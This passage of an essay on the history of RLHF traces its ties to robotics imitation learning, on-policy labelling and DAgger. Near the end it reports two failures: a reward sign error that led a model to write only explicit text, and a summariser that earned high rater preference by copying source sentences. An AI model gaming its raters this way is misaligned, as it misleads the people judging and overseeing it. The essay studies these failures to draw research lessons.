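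*Direct Preference Optimization* has such links too. Two of its authors, Chelsea Finn and Stefano Ermon, had each co-written a well-known paper on imitation or inverse reinforcement learning in 2016, and Finn wrote hers with Abbeel. The people who built these methods therefore had easy access to knowledge of robotics, though it is impossible to tell from their careers how much of it they used.

### What the participants say

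In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay from early 2023, Christiano explained why he had worked on RLHF. Since 2015 he had thought that the simplest plausible way to align a machine was to have people evaluate its actions by their expected consequences, and train it to take actions they rated highly. He expected difficulties because consequences can be hard to judge, and he was interested in remedies such as letting AI systems help the judges. Before 2017, however, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that learning from expensive human evaluations was impractical, so they took no interest in its deeper problems. He wanted a working example to change that. He considered using simulated judgements, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real ones.

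Christiano and Alec Radford next tried the method on an early kind of language model in mid-2017, but the results did not look good enough to pursue on a larger scale. Geoffrey Irving then built a team at OpenAI that finished its first language project in 2019. On this account, games and simulated robots were a first test of an idea that came from thinking about alignment.

The essay does not mention robotics, but this is weak evidence against its influence, because Christiano was answering critics who thought RLHF had hastened dangerous AI and had no reason to list technical sources. The 2017 paper does credit its sources, including Akrour, and says that its way of asking for comparisons closely follows Wilson's. Much of the method therefore came from earlier research on preferences, although Christiano's motive was alignment.

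Other accounts start from people judging results or behaviour, and research on demonstrations has little part in them. Kaufmann and colleagues' survey presents RLHF as building on preference-based reinforcement learning, which includes the work of Akrour and Wilson. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* starts with TAMER and COACH, and Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to *learning to rank*, a technique for ordering search results. Reference lists from 2017 and 2018 likewise credit papers on ratings and comparisons but none on the correspondence problem.

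### Why some lessons did not travel

One possible reason is that the fields had separate conferences and vocabularies. Ziegler and colleagues place their work in a long literature on reinforcement learning for translation, summaries and dialogue, so they had predecessors closer to their own work than robotics. Language researchers also used the term "exposure bias" for much of what roboticists called "compounding error", so someone searching for one term would not find the other. But DAgger, Abbeel and Ng's paper and Wilson's all appeared at general machine learning conferences, which people in both fields read. Separation better explains why Nehaniv and Dautenhahn were not mentioned, since they wrote mainly for roboticists and students of animal imitation.

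Text is also quick and easy to produce, while robots are slow and breakable. Ziegler and colleagues had their model write about two million samples and used at most 60,000 human labels, whereas Physical Intelligence's robots practised in rounds of only a few hundred attempts. Methods such as DART, which keep an unskilled learner out of danger during training, solve a problem that a summarising program doesn't have. This explains well why such methods stayed in robotics, but not why research on teachers' mistakes stayed there too, since human attention is scarce in both fields.

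Pretraining may have made some of the old problems milder. Ziegler and colleagues tested this when they compared reward models trained only on the original model's text with ones that kept receiving labels on the improving model's text. (They call these offline and online data collection.)

| Task | How often people preferred the model trained with fresh labels |
|---|---|
| Continuing a story cheerfully | 50% |
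| Continuing a story with vivid description | 52% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 71% |

On-policy labels made almost no difference for style but mattered a good deal for summaries, where the model trained without them often produced inaccurate statements. Style was perhaps easier because a pretrained model can be trained to identify a cheerful sentence from few examples. A developer who had worked only on style could reasonably have concluded that DAgger's lesson did not apply to language.

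Christiano writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF for making current products useful. In the comments, he guesses that ChatGPT would have had a very similar impact with supervised training on good dialogues, and he mentions head-to-head comparisons in which RLHF had a real but modest effect. A critic replies that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. A direct test would give both methods equally expensive human data. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to run one, but they had already used thousands of hours of raters' time and could not afford to collect a comparable amount of good demonstrations.

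Inconvenience seems to have been enough to make researchers give up on-policy data, even without a deadline. There is less evidence that commercial haste was a cause. Ziegler and colleagues found that fresh labels gave the best summaries, but still decided to stop collecting them continuously. Their reasons were about engineering, and their research project had no product to ship. Labelling, reward modelling and reinforcement learning all ran at once, so a bug in any of them broke the whole system. By the time the company that managed the raters had identified a careless one, some of that person's answers might already have shaped the model. *Direct Preference Optimization*, which came from a university, presents it as an advantage that the model need not generate any text during training.

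Someone guiding a robot's arm by hand can stop the lesson by letting go, but the raters in the same 2019 project had no way to stop the training. One night a software error reversed the sign of the reward. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. They later suggested that any rater should be able to stop the process, as Toyota's factory workers can halt the production line by pulling a cord.

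The remaining explanation is independent reinvention. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches instead of continuously. After each batch, they would train the reward model on all the labels so far, then train the policy, and collect the next batch on the new policy's text. Stiennon and colleagues later did roughly this. The procedure is DAgger's loop, except that people judge the text instead of correcting it. Ziegler and colleagues do not cite DAgger, and support their recommendation with their own difficulties and a 2016 study of dialogue systems. Leike and colleagues likewise justify collecting feedback during training by citing failures from two then-recent projects, including the endless volleys in Pong.

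At least some of these researchers probably knew about DAgger, because Amodei and Christiano had both co-written the 2016 paper that cites it. They may have remembered the idea without thinking of it as a source, or they may have met the same problem and found the obvious solution. We can't determine which from documents. Their experiments gave them their own evidence for on-policy data, so they did not need to rely on the word of roboticists.

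### Did anything useful get lost?

Arguably, language model developers lost nothing by reading so little robotics. They were collecting on-policy labels by 2019, in their first serious project with text. Many robotics methods exist to reduce the number of demonstrations needed or to protect hardware, and a developer who can easily generate samples and afford raters needs to do neither. Christiano argues similarly that much of the older alignment research would have been necessary only if RLHF had required too much human feedback.

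This view is least convincing for teachers' mistakes. In 2019 the raters had instructions to penalise inaccurate summaries but none to penalise copying. The model trained on 60,000 labels learned to copy whole sentences from the original. Copied sentences made up 71% of its sentences for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were looking for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. Kaiser and colleagues had already described systematic faults in teachers in 1995.

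The same project had trouble with scores from 1 to 10, because raters changed their standards as the model changed. MacGlashan and colleagues had measured this effect with virtual dogs two years earlier, in a paper that Christiano and colleagues cite.

OpenAI's researchers probably would not have learned which shortcut their raters would take by reading more robotics research. They noticed the copying by reading the summaries, and within a year Stiennon and colleagues had trained their raters more carefully and obtained summaries that mostly did not copy. Neglecting the robotics research therefore delayed the fix by at most about a year. The delay could be much longer when researchers share a fault with their raters, because nobody then has a reason to rediscover the lesson.
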